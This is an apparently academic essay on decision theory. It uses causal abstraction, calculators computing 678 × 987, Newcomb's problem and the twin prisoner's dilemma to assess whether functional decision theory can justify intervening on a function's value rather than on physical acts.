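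Getting a definite answer from Model A when we put a different number in for F doesn't show that there should be an arrow at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an equation that links the moon's gravitational pull to the tides. With the pull as the independent variable, we can calculate how the tides would change for different values of it, which looks like the claim that the moon causes the tides. But we could equally well write the equation the other way round and calculate the pull from the tides, so being able to put numbers into an equation doesn't show that we wrote it in the right direction.

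### One abstract model, many machines

The derivation connects F to particular pieces of hardware, and a defender of logical decision theories can object that this misses what is special about an abstract model. The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both implement the model with K, R and D, and so would a brass machine with gears if some part of it played the role of R. The intervention do(R = 669,168) is a definite operation on this shared model and makes no reference to Mongolia. It isn't empty, because R has many possible values, and its effects aren't up to the modeller, because an engineer could check them on any machine that implements the model.

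The defender can go further and remove the register. Consider a model with only two variables:

```
In  := 678
Out := In × 987
```

This model is an abstraction of every working machine that multiplies by 987, whether by long multiplication or repeated addition. The intervention do(Out = 669,168) therefore seems to act on the computation itself rather than on any particular instance. Yudkowsky and Soares want something very similar when they distinguish intervening on a type from intervening on a token. If the computation's output is different, surely the output of everything that carries it out is different too.

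One reply is that the intervention describes a modified algorithm. As Geiger, Harding and Icard note, a model after an intervention is "simply another model" over the same variables. In the new model, Out is 669,168 whatever In is. The old model still exists and still gives 669,186, and it is the one both calculators implement. Similarly, changing the rules of chess so that bishops can also move like rooks creates another game, but doesn't give bishops new moves in games played under the old rules.

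As it stands, this reply proves too much. Every intervention produces another model, including do(R = 669,168) in a model of the Mongolian calculator alone, and we do learn something about the calculator from that one. It is informative because the change in the model is linked to a change in the machine. When the engineer overwrites the 20 bits of the Mongolian register, that machine stops behaving like the original model and starts behaving like the modified one, so we can use the modified model to predict what its screen will show. Changes to the bits of the machine on Neptune are separately linked to the same abstract intervention. As long as nobody changes those bits, the original model is still the right one for Neptune.

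The shared model therefore supports a general claim about every machine that implements it. If somebody sets a machine's output to 669,168, the parts of that machine that depend on the output will respond accordingly. This is like saying that anyone who takes a certain pill falls asleep, which doesn't imply that everyone falls asleep when one person takes it. Unless we have a reason from outside causal abstraction to treat the two machines together, somebody has to intervene on both to change the number on both screens.

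With this addition, the reply succeeds, and it also applies to the two-variable model. Setting Out to 669,168 replaces multiplication by 987 with a constant function, without giving multiplication a new value. The recursive functions that Geiger, Harding and Icard leave out of their computational models are similar, since changing one input-output pair gives a different function. In a 1950 passage that Dewhurst quotes, Turing similarly wrote that abstract computing machines, unlike physical ones, are by definition "incapable of errors of functioning".

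The defender can still ask what would happen if both calculators ran the modified algorithm. Both screens would show 669,168, but the machines would then be running a different program.

### Variables that cannot vary separately

Setting a pixel count in Beckers and Halpern's grid raises the same difficulty as setting the product, because the number of black pixels in the upper half limits the number in the left half. They say that when high-level variables are logically dependent in this way, not all interventions on them are meaningful. One remedy is to choose other variables, such as a single count of the black pixels in the three quarters of the grid that the upper and left halves cover together. Every intervention on that count corresponds to an intervention on the pixels.

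Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, addresses the problem for mental properties, which many philosophers think depend on the physical state of the brain. A set of variables meets the relevant condition, independent fixability, if separate interventions can set the variables to any combination of the values each could take individually. Here "can" means that the combination is not ruled out by logic, mathematics, definitions, or relations such as that of a whole to its parts. The keypad and the register meet the condition, since somebody can type 678 and write any 20-bit number into the register. The keypad and the product of 987 with the number on it do not meet the condition, because that number determines the product.

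A variable can fail this condition and still be a cause. Woodward's framework allows mental properties to have effects even though they depend on physical ones. A mental property can still vary, as long as the brain varies with it. The product 678 × 987 can't be treated as a cause in the same way, because no change to anything else would make it a different number.

Many interventions are beyond anybody's power, but Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Woodward and others require only that manipulation be possible in principle. For example, nobody can change the moon's mass to see what happens to the tides, yet the moon could have had a different mass. The obstacle to changing the product is logical or conceptual, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has a separate section on alleged causes that nobody could manipulate for such reasons.

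Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, build such relations into the formalism, and see their work as making Woodward's informal suggestions precise. Besides variables and rules, their models have a set of permitted states. In a simplified example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. In an ordinary causal model, one could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, but a constraint excludes that state because 120 and 70 make 190.

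An intervention that conflicts with a constraint has no solution, because no permitted state satisfies all the rules. Beckers and colleagues count a claim about an intervention as true if it holds in every solution, so when there are none, every claim is true by default. Their example is a model of heatstroke with one variable for the temperature in Celsius and another for the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The weather fixes the Celsius variable at 35, and heatstroke occurs at 40 or above. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 (40 °C) while the weather keeps the Celsius variable at 35, there is no solution. It is then true by default both that the patient would get heatstroke and that the patient would not.

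Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation called disconnection, which removes a variable's causal rule and lets the constraints determine its value. Disconnecting the Celsius variable lets it rise to 40 when the Fahrenheit variable is 104, and the patient gets heatstroke. The choice of variable to disconnect can change the result. Suppose a point lies 3 units across and 4 units up from a corner, and we want to move it to 6 units across. It ends up 4 units up if we slide it sideways, but 8 units up if we slide it along the line from the corner. Rotating it about the corner won't work, because it is only 5 units from the corner.

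Disconnection shows clearly how a register differs from a product. Beckers and colleagues note that one can combine a low-level and a high-level model into a single model, with τ as the constraint that links them. For the Mongolian calculator, the constraint would be that R is the number encoded by the register's 20 bits. If we set R to 669,168 and leave the rules for the bits alone, the combined model has no solution, because the multiplication still produces the bits of 669,186. If we disconnect the 20 bits from those rules, exactly one setting of the bits satisfies the constraint, and the engineer writes that setting into the register.

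Now P is the product of two numbers on the keypad, K and J, with the constraint P = K × J. K is 678 and J is 987. Setting P to 669,168 has no solution. Disconnecting only K or only J doesn't help, because 669,168 is not a multiple of 987 or 678. Disconnecting both allows several solutions, including 432 × 1,549 and 16 × 41,823. Beckers and colleagues call this an ambiguous intervention, since there is more than one way to carry it out. In every solution, though, somebody has typed different numbers and the product is correct for those numbers.

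To keep the inputs at 678 and 987, we would have to make P = 669,186 a constraint. Then do(P = 669,168) has no solution no matter what we disconnect, because disconnecting removes causal rules but not constraints. We could delete the constraint, but P would then be an ordinary variable whose value can differ from the product, like F when it had two values.

### A different input or a different program

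There are two ordinary ways to get another number from a working calculator. Somebody can type a different number, or somebody can change the program, for instance by making it subtract 18 after multiplying. Both are possible, and they differ from each other as well as from overwriting the register:

| Change | Number typed | What the machine does | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 678 | multiplies by 987 | 669,186 |
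| Different input | 679 | multiplies by 987 | 670,173 |
| Different program | 678 | multiplies by 987, then subtracts 18 | 669,168 |
| Overwritten register | 678 | shows the number written into the register | 669,168 |

Given a different input, the calculator correctly answers a different question. Dewhurst quotes Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, who was baffled when people asked whether his machine would give the right answers from the wrong figures. Given a different program, the machine can run perfectly and display 669,168. If its owner wanted the product, Piccinini would call this a miscomputation due to incorrect programming, while Dewhurst would attribute the mistake to the programmer rather than the machine.

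Changing the input or the program does not give the original function a different value at the original input. For the agent who faces her psychological twin, a different input might be a game with other payoffs, in which her actual decision function could well return "defect". A different program would make her another kind of agent. Under FDT, she supposes that her actual function, given the actual game, returns a different value from the one it does return.

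## Intervening on all instances at once

The agent who faces her twin may not need to suppose, as FDT requires, that her decision function has a different value. To compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, she could suppose that somebody overwrites the outputs in both rooms. This is a joint intervention, which sets the outputs of several instances to the same value. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek counts the need for a theory of counterpossibles among the challenges to FDT. Supposing a joint intervention requires no such theory, because the intervention is possible. But the joint intervention doesn't always favour the same choice as FDT's supposition, and it is unclear why an agent in one room is entitled to suppose that both outputs are set.

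### Setting one twin and setting both

Let A be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if she defects, and let B be the same for her twin. The payoffs then fit into one rule for M, the agent's winnings in dollars:

```
M := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

The agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects. If she supposes that only her own output, A, is set, her twin's output, B, keeps its value, and do(A = 0) gives her $1,000 more than do(A = 1). If she supposes that both outputs are set, do(A = 1, B = 1) gives her $1,000,000 and do(A = 0, B = 0) gives her $1,000, so she gets $999,000 more by cooperating.

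Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in this area, has the same arithmetic. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Here A is 1 if the agent takes only the opaque box, and B is 1 if the opaque box is full. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent's decision procedure, that copy corresponds to the twin. CDT recommends taking both boxes, and FDT recommends only the opaque one.

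### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions. In their example, Carl, a CDT agent, takes both boxes from a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, Carl says he would have left with nothing. But then the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

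They think the mistake can be expensive. In one of their cases, an agent in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever city Death has perfectly predicted she will be. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She will die either way, so she should stay and save the money. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever option she expects to take, she wants to take the other.

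Now somebody offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has an even chance of surviving. She turns it down because, by her reckoning, tossing the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus the dollar, and the better of those two options is worth at least their average.

Defenders of CDT usually argue that the boxes are already full or empty. Whatever they contain, taking both gets the agent $1,000 more and so dominates taking one. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, add that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument only restates CDT, since it assumes that the prediction should stay fixed when the act changes. If we instead hold fixed the match between prediction and act, taking one box dominates.

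A causal decision theorist can also object to the word "impossible". Just as an overwritten calculator can show a wrong sum, a cosmic ray could make Carl's arm leave the transparent box behind. The predictor would then have been right about Carl's decision procedure but wrong about what his arm would do. Carl's supposition contradicts the stipulation that the predictor never errs, but it is logically possible, unlike the supposition that a false sum is true. I think this answers the charge as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, but not a weaker version of it.

 

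Carl knows that no cosmic ray is coming. To try to settle what his deliberation will conclude, he imagines cases where his arm's movement doesn't match that conclusion.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests that causal decision theorists can keep some of what FDT promises by evaluating characters as well as acts. Defecting against the twin is then the right act, but it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example if she will play many such games or if other players can tell what she is like. Becoming that sort of person has ordinary causal effects, so CDT can take them into account.

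### How causal abstraction handles a joint intervention

Causal abstraction allows several variables to be set at once. Suppose the hardware model L includes both calculators. To carry out do(R = 669,168, R′ = 669,168), one engineer holds 20 bits in the calculator in Mongolia and another holds 20 bits in the one on Neptune. The map ω translates the two overwrites together into this intervention, and the abstract model correctly predicts that both screens will show 669,168.

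The definitions also allow a model with a single variable, J, for both registers. A modeller puts all 40 bits into one group and defines τ to return a number only when the two registers agree. The modeller then does the same for the keypads and the screens. In this model, do(J = 669,168) is one intervention that changes both screens. Overwriting the Mongolian register alone has no counterpart in the model, just as setting only 12 of the 20 bits had no counterpart in the earlier model.

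This resembles the intervention on a type that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But a function-value variable is supposed to be separate from the registers and determine them, whereas J is only a name for the two registers together, so changing it requires changing the hardware in both places.

So "if somebody made both twins defect, each would get $1,000" is as legitimate as the engineer's sentence about the calculator. But after this joint intervention, the twins' choices match because somebody made them match, whereas FDT requires them to match because the twins implement the same function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe implementations of one function as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

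### What a joint intervention leaves alone

The difference shows up in anything that carries information about the function's value but was not overwritten. If both calculators work by repeated addition, overwriting their final registers leaves the previous running total at 668,199. Anyone who reads that total and adds 987 still gets 669,186. Similarly, if engineers force both twins to defect at the last moment, the notes the twins made while deliberating may still contain arguments for cooperation.

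Some systems can establish a function's value without running the function. Multiplying the last digits is enough to rule out 669,168 as the product of 678 and 987. Since 8 × 7 is 56, the product must end in 6.

For example, suppose the predictor in a version of Newcomb's problem has the code of the agent's decision function f and a full description x of the problem. She looks for a formal proof that f(x) is "one box" instead of simulating the agent. She gives any proof she finds to a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from the lines before it, and fills the opaque box if the checker accepts the proof. The checker never runs f, so it isn't an instance of f.

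If somebody now overwrites every instance of f so that it outputs "two boxes", the checker's verdict and the contents of the opaque box stay the same, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If f(x) itself were "two boxes", there would presumably be no valid proof that it was "one box", and the opaque box would be empty.

| What the agent supposes set | Predictor runs f perfectly | Predictor relies on the proof checker |
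|---|---|---|
| Her own output | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The output of every instance | One box, by $999,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The value of f(x) | One box, by $999,000 | One box, by $999,000 |

If the modeller also overwrites the checker's verdict, the recommendation in the middle row becomes one box in both columns. But the reason to overwrite the verdict is that it would be different if f(x) were different, so the modeller would be using FDT's supposition to choose the joint intervention that was meant to replace that supposition.

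The checker is an invented case, but Yudkowsky and Soares also have in mind predictors who don't run the agent's decision function. Their predictor has an accurate representation of the function, which might be a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. MacAskill points out that many predictors would lack even such a representation. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality can do better than chance. MacAskill argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking two boxes, although the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

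The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, is willing to accept taking two boxes in some of these cases. He also thinks the link can be partial. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. If one of these Scots chose differently, the others who read it might too, but perhaps there are too few of them to change the prediction. A joint intervention can represent this once someone decides which Scots to include.

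### Why an agent in one room may suppose both outputs set

The agent can move only her own hand, but Levinstein and Soares argue that she also controls the algorithm her twin implements. They reason that she controls her own algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect, and that her twin implements the same one.

The argument depends on what it means to control an algorithm. If it means determining what happens when one particular brain runs it, then she controls what happens in her own room, and nothing follows about the other room. If it means determining what the algorithm returns wherever it runs, the conclusion follows, but a causal decision theorist will deny that she has that kind of control. Causal abstraction doesn't help her, because setting one instance never translates into setting both.

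Being possible is also not enough to justify the joint intervention. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1% chance. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In principle, someone could intervene on both the lesion and the smoking. Smoking with the lesion would be worth $11,000 on average, and refraining without it would be worth $990,000. If agents could choose by comparing any joint interventions, this comparison would favor refraining. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because the agent's choice has no influence on whether she has the lesion. Defenders of FDT therefore need a reason to set the twin's output along with the agent's but not the lesion, and they argue that the twin computes the same function as the agent.

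An agent in Newcomb's problem might also have a reason to take one box if she is unsure whether she is the predictor's simulation. Suppose she thinks the odds are even and wants the real agent to be rich. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box, and if she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average, even though she is intervening only on her own output. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects this reasoning because the agent knows she is conscious, whereas we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Even if the reasoning works, it doesn't give the twins a reason to cooperate, because whichever twin an agent is, defecting adds $1,000 to her own winnings and doesn't affect the other twin's choice.

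Demski suggests that an agent might learn from experience to suppose that all instances change together. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself sees both make the same move every time. It may find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two are running on separate computers. An engineer could correct that inference by overwriting one robot's move, since the copy's move would stay the same. But if nobody interferes, the robot never sees a case where treating the two moves as one leads to a mistake.

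### Which systems count as instances

To overwrite every instance, one must know which systems are instances. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. Asked for 2 + 2, the first shows 4 and the second shows –4. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator adds and then reverses the sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" in that country, they run the same algorithm. Nothing physical distinguishes the two cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, likewise depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

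Defenders of FDT reply that the theory only needs the two outputs to depend on a common function, which they can do without being identical. The foreign calculator has to compute the sum correctly to show it with the wrong sign, so both screens depend on the sum whatever the minus sign means.

The twin game supports this reply, at least for differences in notation. Suppose the twins are robots with the same program, but the second robot's wires are crossed, so that it defects when the program outputs "cooperate" and cooperates when the program outputs "defect". The first robot gets nothing if the program outputs "cooperate" and $1,001,000 if it outputs "defect". We can describe the second robot as running the same program with crossed wires or the opposite program with normal wires. Under either description, the robots always make opposite moves, and the first should defect.

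MacAskill's other worry is harder to answer. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough for a system to run an algorithm, then a great many systems run many algorithms. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account of computation must not have this result. He thinks we need such an account for other reasons too, such as saying which organisms are suffering, if suffering depends on what computations occur.

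Causal abstraction demands more of a mapping than a match between states, since the mapping must also get interventions right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a proof that this isn't enough if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. The theorem covers neural networks that meet five conditions:

- The network has a countable set of possible inputs.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
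- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, as long as the test uses only interchange interventions and combinations of them. This is because the mapping in effect carries out the algorithm itself. The second condition ensures that the activations identify the input, so the mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate values from them. The third ensures that, after an interchange, some pattern of activations will produce the algorithm's answer, and the mapping can select that pattern.

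The accompanying experiments show that researchers can sometimes find such mappings in practice. One task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the right answer is "Juana". The researchers trained flexible mappings between an algorithm that can do this task and language models with random weights, which can't. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, but it was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

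The theorem undermines FDT less than it might seem to. Its last condition fixes the network's output for every input, so the many algorithms that the network implements all compute the same function, and FDT is about functions. MacAskill's objection concerns an earlier step, choosing which physical states count as inputs and outputs. The theorem takes that choice as given, but nobody has made it for the US economy.

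Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, since the mapping gives real control over the network. They add that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do with new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do so. The same standard would rule out most accidental twins. For example, someone might match last year's economic data to an agent's past decisions, but the match would probably fail at her next decision.

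A variant called pragmatic FDT makes this kind of evidence part of the decision. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then uses ordinary methods, such as comparing code or trying many inputs, to look for systems whose behaviour matches her own decision process once inputs and outputs are relabelled. For each candidate, she estimates the probability p that the match is real. She assumes that with probability p her choice also sets the other system's output, and that otherwise the system does what CDT would expect. She departs from CDT only if she expects more utility from doing so under these assumptions.

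In the twin game, suppose she expects the twin to defect if the match isn't real. If p is her probability that the match is real, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000, and defecting, as CDT recommends, is worth $1,000. She cooperates if p is above 0.1%. She can ignore the US economy until somebody finds a match she could exploit. The proof checker may count, even though it never runs f, because its verdicts match her choices across many problems.

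Pragmatic FDT thus uses joint interventions, weighted by probability, instead of counterpossibles. It can also distinguish the twin case from the lesion case by experiment. Changing the payoffs in both rooms may change both twins' choices, and they will change together. Raising the price of cigarettes reduces smoking but not the number of people with the lesion. However, these experiments show how the twins respond to different games, while the agent wants to know what her twin would do if she herself chose differently in this one. The only direct experiment on that is to overwrite her output and leave the twin alone, which doesn't change what the twin does.

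## Treating the function's value as a variable in the agent's model

An agent can suppose that both rooms change together by making the change in her model of them. She includes one variable for the output of the decision function, draws arrows from it to her act and to her twin's, and sets that variable. TDT and FDT both work this way. The example of the two calculators provides a good argument for including such a variable, but it is less clear that the same argument justifies setting it.

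### Two screens and one unknown

Suppose you have inspected both calculators but have not done the multiplication. You know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you have no reason to favour either number. The screens in Mongolia and on Neptune therefore each have a 50% chance of showing 669,186. If the screens were independent, the chance that both show 669,186 would be 25%. But you are sure they will match, so the chance is 50%.

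Yudkowsky illustrates this with bets. You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, or $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the one on Neptune shows 669,168. You would not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because the calculators would have to show different answers. You would pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if at least one happens, since one of them must.

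Correlations often come from a common cause, and these calculators have one, the factory that built them. But you have already checked every transistor, so you can learn nothing more about either machine from the factory's history. Statisticians say that your inspection screens off the factory. If you knew the full physical state of two dice in the air, you would learn nothing new about one by seeing how the other landed. You know the full physical state of the calculators too, but you still learn about the one on Neptune by looking at the one in Mongolia, because you don't know the result of the multiplication.

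Yudkowsky adds a variable for that result, O_P. C_M and C_N are the physical states of the two machines, and O_M and O_N are the numbers on their screens:

```
O_P := f4(u4)
O_M := f5(O_P, C_M)
O_N := f6(O_P, C_N)
```

The term u4 represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic and gives the two candidates even odds. According to f5 and f6, a working calculator shows the value of O_P. You can't observe O_P directly and can only infer it from something it has an arrow to, such as a screen, a pocket calculator or your own working on paper.

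The diagram also works when the calculators can make errors. Suppose each calculator has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong candidate. The chance that both show 669,186 is then 49.01%, and reading 669,186 in Mongolia raises the chance of seeing it on Neptune from 50% to 98.02%. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. You would conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator is wrong, just as a doctor infers one disease from several test results.

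### Setting a screen and setting the product

We can now compare an intervention on a screen with one on the product. The table gives what you should believe if you haven't done the multiplication and neither machine has a fault:

| | O_P | Mongolian screen | Neptune's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | even odds | even odds | even odds, matching Mongolia |
| You read 669,168 in Mongolia | 669,168 | 669,168 | 669,168 |
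| do(O_M = 669,168) | even odds | 669,168 | even odds |
| do(O_P = 669,168) | 669,168 | 669,168 | 669,168 |

If an engineer overwrites the screen in Mongolia, you learn nothing about the product, so your beliefs about the screen on Neptune don't change. Setting O_P, the variable for the function's value, changes both screens, which is what a logical decision theorist wants.

Setting O_P also gives the same results as learning its value from a screen, because O_P has no incoming arrows for the intervention to cut. While you don't know the product, do(O_P = 669,168) can simply mean "suppose I find out that the product is 669,168". That supposition is harmless, and people make similar ones whenever they check their arithmetic. Once you know the product, setting O_P is no longer equivalent to learning its value, because you can no longer learn that the product is 669,168.

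The intervention on O_P also leaves C_M unchanged, so it describes a calculator that is in the exact state you inspected, with nobody interfering, but shows 669,168. A real calculator in that state always shows 669,186. The model permits 669,168 because f5 treats the product and the machine's state as separate inputs, whereas the real machine has no separate input for the product. With enough patience, you could predict the screen from C_M alone by following the current through every gate, which would leave no uncertainty for O_P to represent.

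The P in O_P stands for "Platonic", after the view that mathematical objects exist outside space and time, but Yudkowsky says the variable doesn't assume that view. He claims that our uncertainty about computations behaves like uncertainty about a cause, since it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off. He warns against reading the diagram as if the product physically changed what appears on a screen. Fundamental physics has no object called a "calculator" either, he points out, yet diagrams with a calculator in them make good predictions. The comparison is fair for prediction but not for intervention, since an engineer can alter a calculator by changing its transistors but has no way to alter the product.

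### FDT's formula

In FDT, the agent's model includes variables like O_P from the start. For example, it has a variable for 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and updates the model to a scenario where the sentence holds. An agent could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false (both concern prime numbers). She could also suppose, for each action, that her decision function returns that action. But they say it isn't clear how to define this operator.

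Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph, G, which shows how changing one logical variable affects everything else. With P for her probabilities and x for her observations, she can then use Pearl's do:

```
FDT(P, G, x) := the action a with the highest expected value
                under do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)
```

The same expression appears on both sides of the definition with different meanings. On the left, it is the action the procedure returns, while inside the do operator it is the name of a variable in the agent's model. The paper underlines the inputs to mark this second use. The definition isn't circular, because the agent can have a variable for her own output without knowing its value, and a standard technique lets a program contain an accurate description of itself.

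Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Fiona follows FDT. In her graph, the output of her decision function has an arrow to her act and another to the prediction, which determines whether the opaque box is full. If she sets the output to "one box", the box is full with probability 99%, and if she sets it to "two boxes", the probability is 1%:

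```
One box:    0.99 × $1,000,000                  = $990,000
Two boxes:  0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  =  $11,000
```

Carl, who follows CDT, sets his physical act instead. His graph has no arrow from the act to the box, so he always calculates that taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Fiona and Carl both calculate correctly from their own graphs, so the choice between one box and two depends on which variable they should set and which arrows lead from it.

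The formula doesn't include a method for constructing the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT has shakier foundations than CDT in this respect, because Pearl has explained how to find causal structure by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

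CDT has difficulties with its graphs too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent's action comes from many transistors or neurons, so it isn't obvious how to represent the action as a single variable. An agent might also be spread over several machines, or some of its actions might take so much computation that it overheats. But these are problems of describing a physical system, and an engineer can test a proposed description by intervening on the system.

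### Hypotheticals as tools

Yudkowsky and Soares treat hypotheticals as tools the agent reasons with, so setting a function's value does not mean trying to change mathematics. For each action, the agent makes a modified copy of her world model, works out how good the result would be, and then discards the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these copies to notes on scratch paper. The copies are not beliefs, and they need not describe possible worlds.

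CDT agents also intervene only on a model. When Carl sets his act to "one box" in his model, his arm doesn't move. Likewise, you can write the false equation "678 × 987 = 669,168" on a piece of paper and work out what follows from it without changing the product. Nobody can make a function have a different value, but this is no objection to FDT because Fiona never tries to.

But Fiona could write anything on scratch paper, including a hypothetical in which taking two boxes makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box, and she would then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares would certainly call this a bad hypothetical. They say that CDT's hypotheticals are malformed because they break too many correlations, and that those of evidential decision theory (EDT), which compares acts by how good the news of them would be, keep too many. They therefore need a standard for good hypotheticals,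 and the idea that hypotheticals are tools doesn't provide one.

Carl can test some of his notes by experiment. If he writes that taking one box would leave the contents of the opaque box unchanged, somebody could test this by moving his arm to take one box and then looking inside. Fiona's only comparable evidence for her note about her decision function is the correlation that led her to include the variable.

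### From correlation to surgery

Correlations alone usually don't determine what an intervention would do. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) makes this point about models in which several agents act over time. Different causal models can fit the same observations but give different counterfactuals, so observations don't determine the counterfactuals without further assumptions.

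An experiment on the calculators can rule out one rival diagram, which has no O_P and an arrow straight from the Mongolian screen to the one on Neptune. That diagram also fits the match between the screens, but it implies that overwriting the Mongolian screen would change the one on Neptune. An engineer can show that it doesn't, which counts in favour of the diagram with O_P. People test causal abstractions this way, by changing the hardware and checking whether the simpler model predicted the result. But the experiment sets a screen, and nobody can set O_P, so no experiment of this kind tests what the diagram implies about setting it.

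A third calculator shows why this matters. Suppose one on the Moon is working out 677 × 987. You know that its answer must be 987 less than the other product, so it will show 668,199 or 668,181. Let Q be the answer to this third multiplication. There are two ways to add it to the diagram:

```
Diagram 1                          Diagram 2
O_P := 669,186 or 669,168          Q   := 668,199 or 668,181
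Q   := O_P − 987                   O_P := Q + 987
```

Both diagrams give the same probabilities for all three screens, and both correctly predict what happens if somebody overwrites any of them. But under do(O_P = 669,168), the calculator on the Moon shows 668,181 in Diagram 1, while in Diagram 2 its answer is as uncertain as before.

Neither 677 × 987 nor 678 × 987 comes first in arithmetic, and the order in which a machine computes them depends on its method. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition works out 677 × 987 on the way to 678 × 987, which might seem to favour Diagram 2. But another machine could get 677 × 987 by subtracting 987 from 678 × 987, and long multiplication can find either product without the other.

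Yudkowsky suggests that when two mathematical statements each imply the other, we may as well represent them with a single variable. That would make the Moon's screen change along with the others. However, he suggests this to keep probabilities consistent, and says that Bayesian networks, the diagrams he uses, seem poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs.

The same gap appears in decision problems. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that, after some renaming, one table of probabilities serves for both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Carl can also use one graph for both, but Fiona needs an arrow from her decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem and no arrow from it to cancer in the lesion problem. She can't get this difference from the table, so she relies on the problem descriptions, in which a predictor reasons about her and a lesion doesn't.

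Fiona can use Yudkowsky's inspection test to identify pairs of events that share an unknown computation. If you know whether somebody has the lesion, you learn nothing more about her risk of cancer from the fact that she smokes. But if you know the complete physical state of an agent and of the simulation that predicts her, and haven't worked out what either will do, you still learn about the prediction from her choice. Fiona can't use the test to work out how the rest of the world would differ if the shared computation had another result, as the calculator on the Moon shows.

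Yudkowsky says repeatedly that people can use his diagrams to assign probabilities without following TDT's decision rule. To argue for the rule, he imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand people play Newcomb's problem. Bob correctly predicts each player's winnings because he knows that the predictor's forecast will match the player's choice. When his own turn comes, he cuts the link between his choice and whatever produced it, and treats the contents of the box as independent of what he does. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

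Bob can reasonably answer that he expects to take both boxes and find the opaque one empty, so he predicts his own winnings just as he predicted everyone else's. He cuts the link only to ask what his arm would cause, and he could ask the same about any other player's arm. If this is right, Bob should include the shared variable in his model but still has no reason to set it when he chooses.

Yudkowsky justifies the direction of another arrow with something closer to an experiment. When a predictor uses an imperfect model of an agent called Andy, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction. If somebody changed a parameter in Andy's algorithm, the predictor would change her model of him, but a change in her model wouldn't change Andy. Somebody could actually try this, but it would show how the prediction depends on which program Andy runs, not how it depends on the output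 of his existing program. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning somewhat ad hoc.

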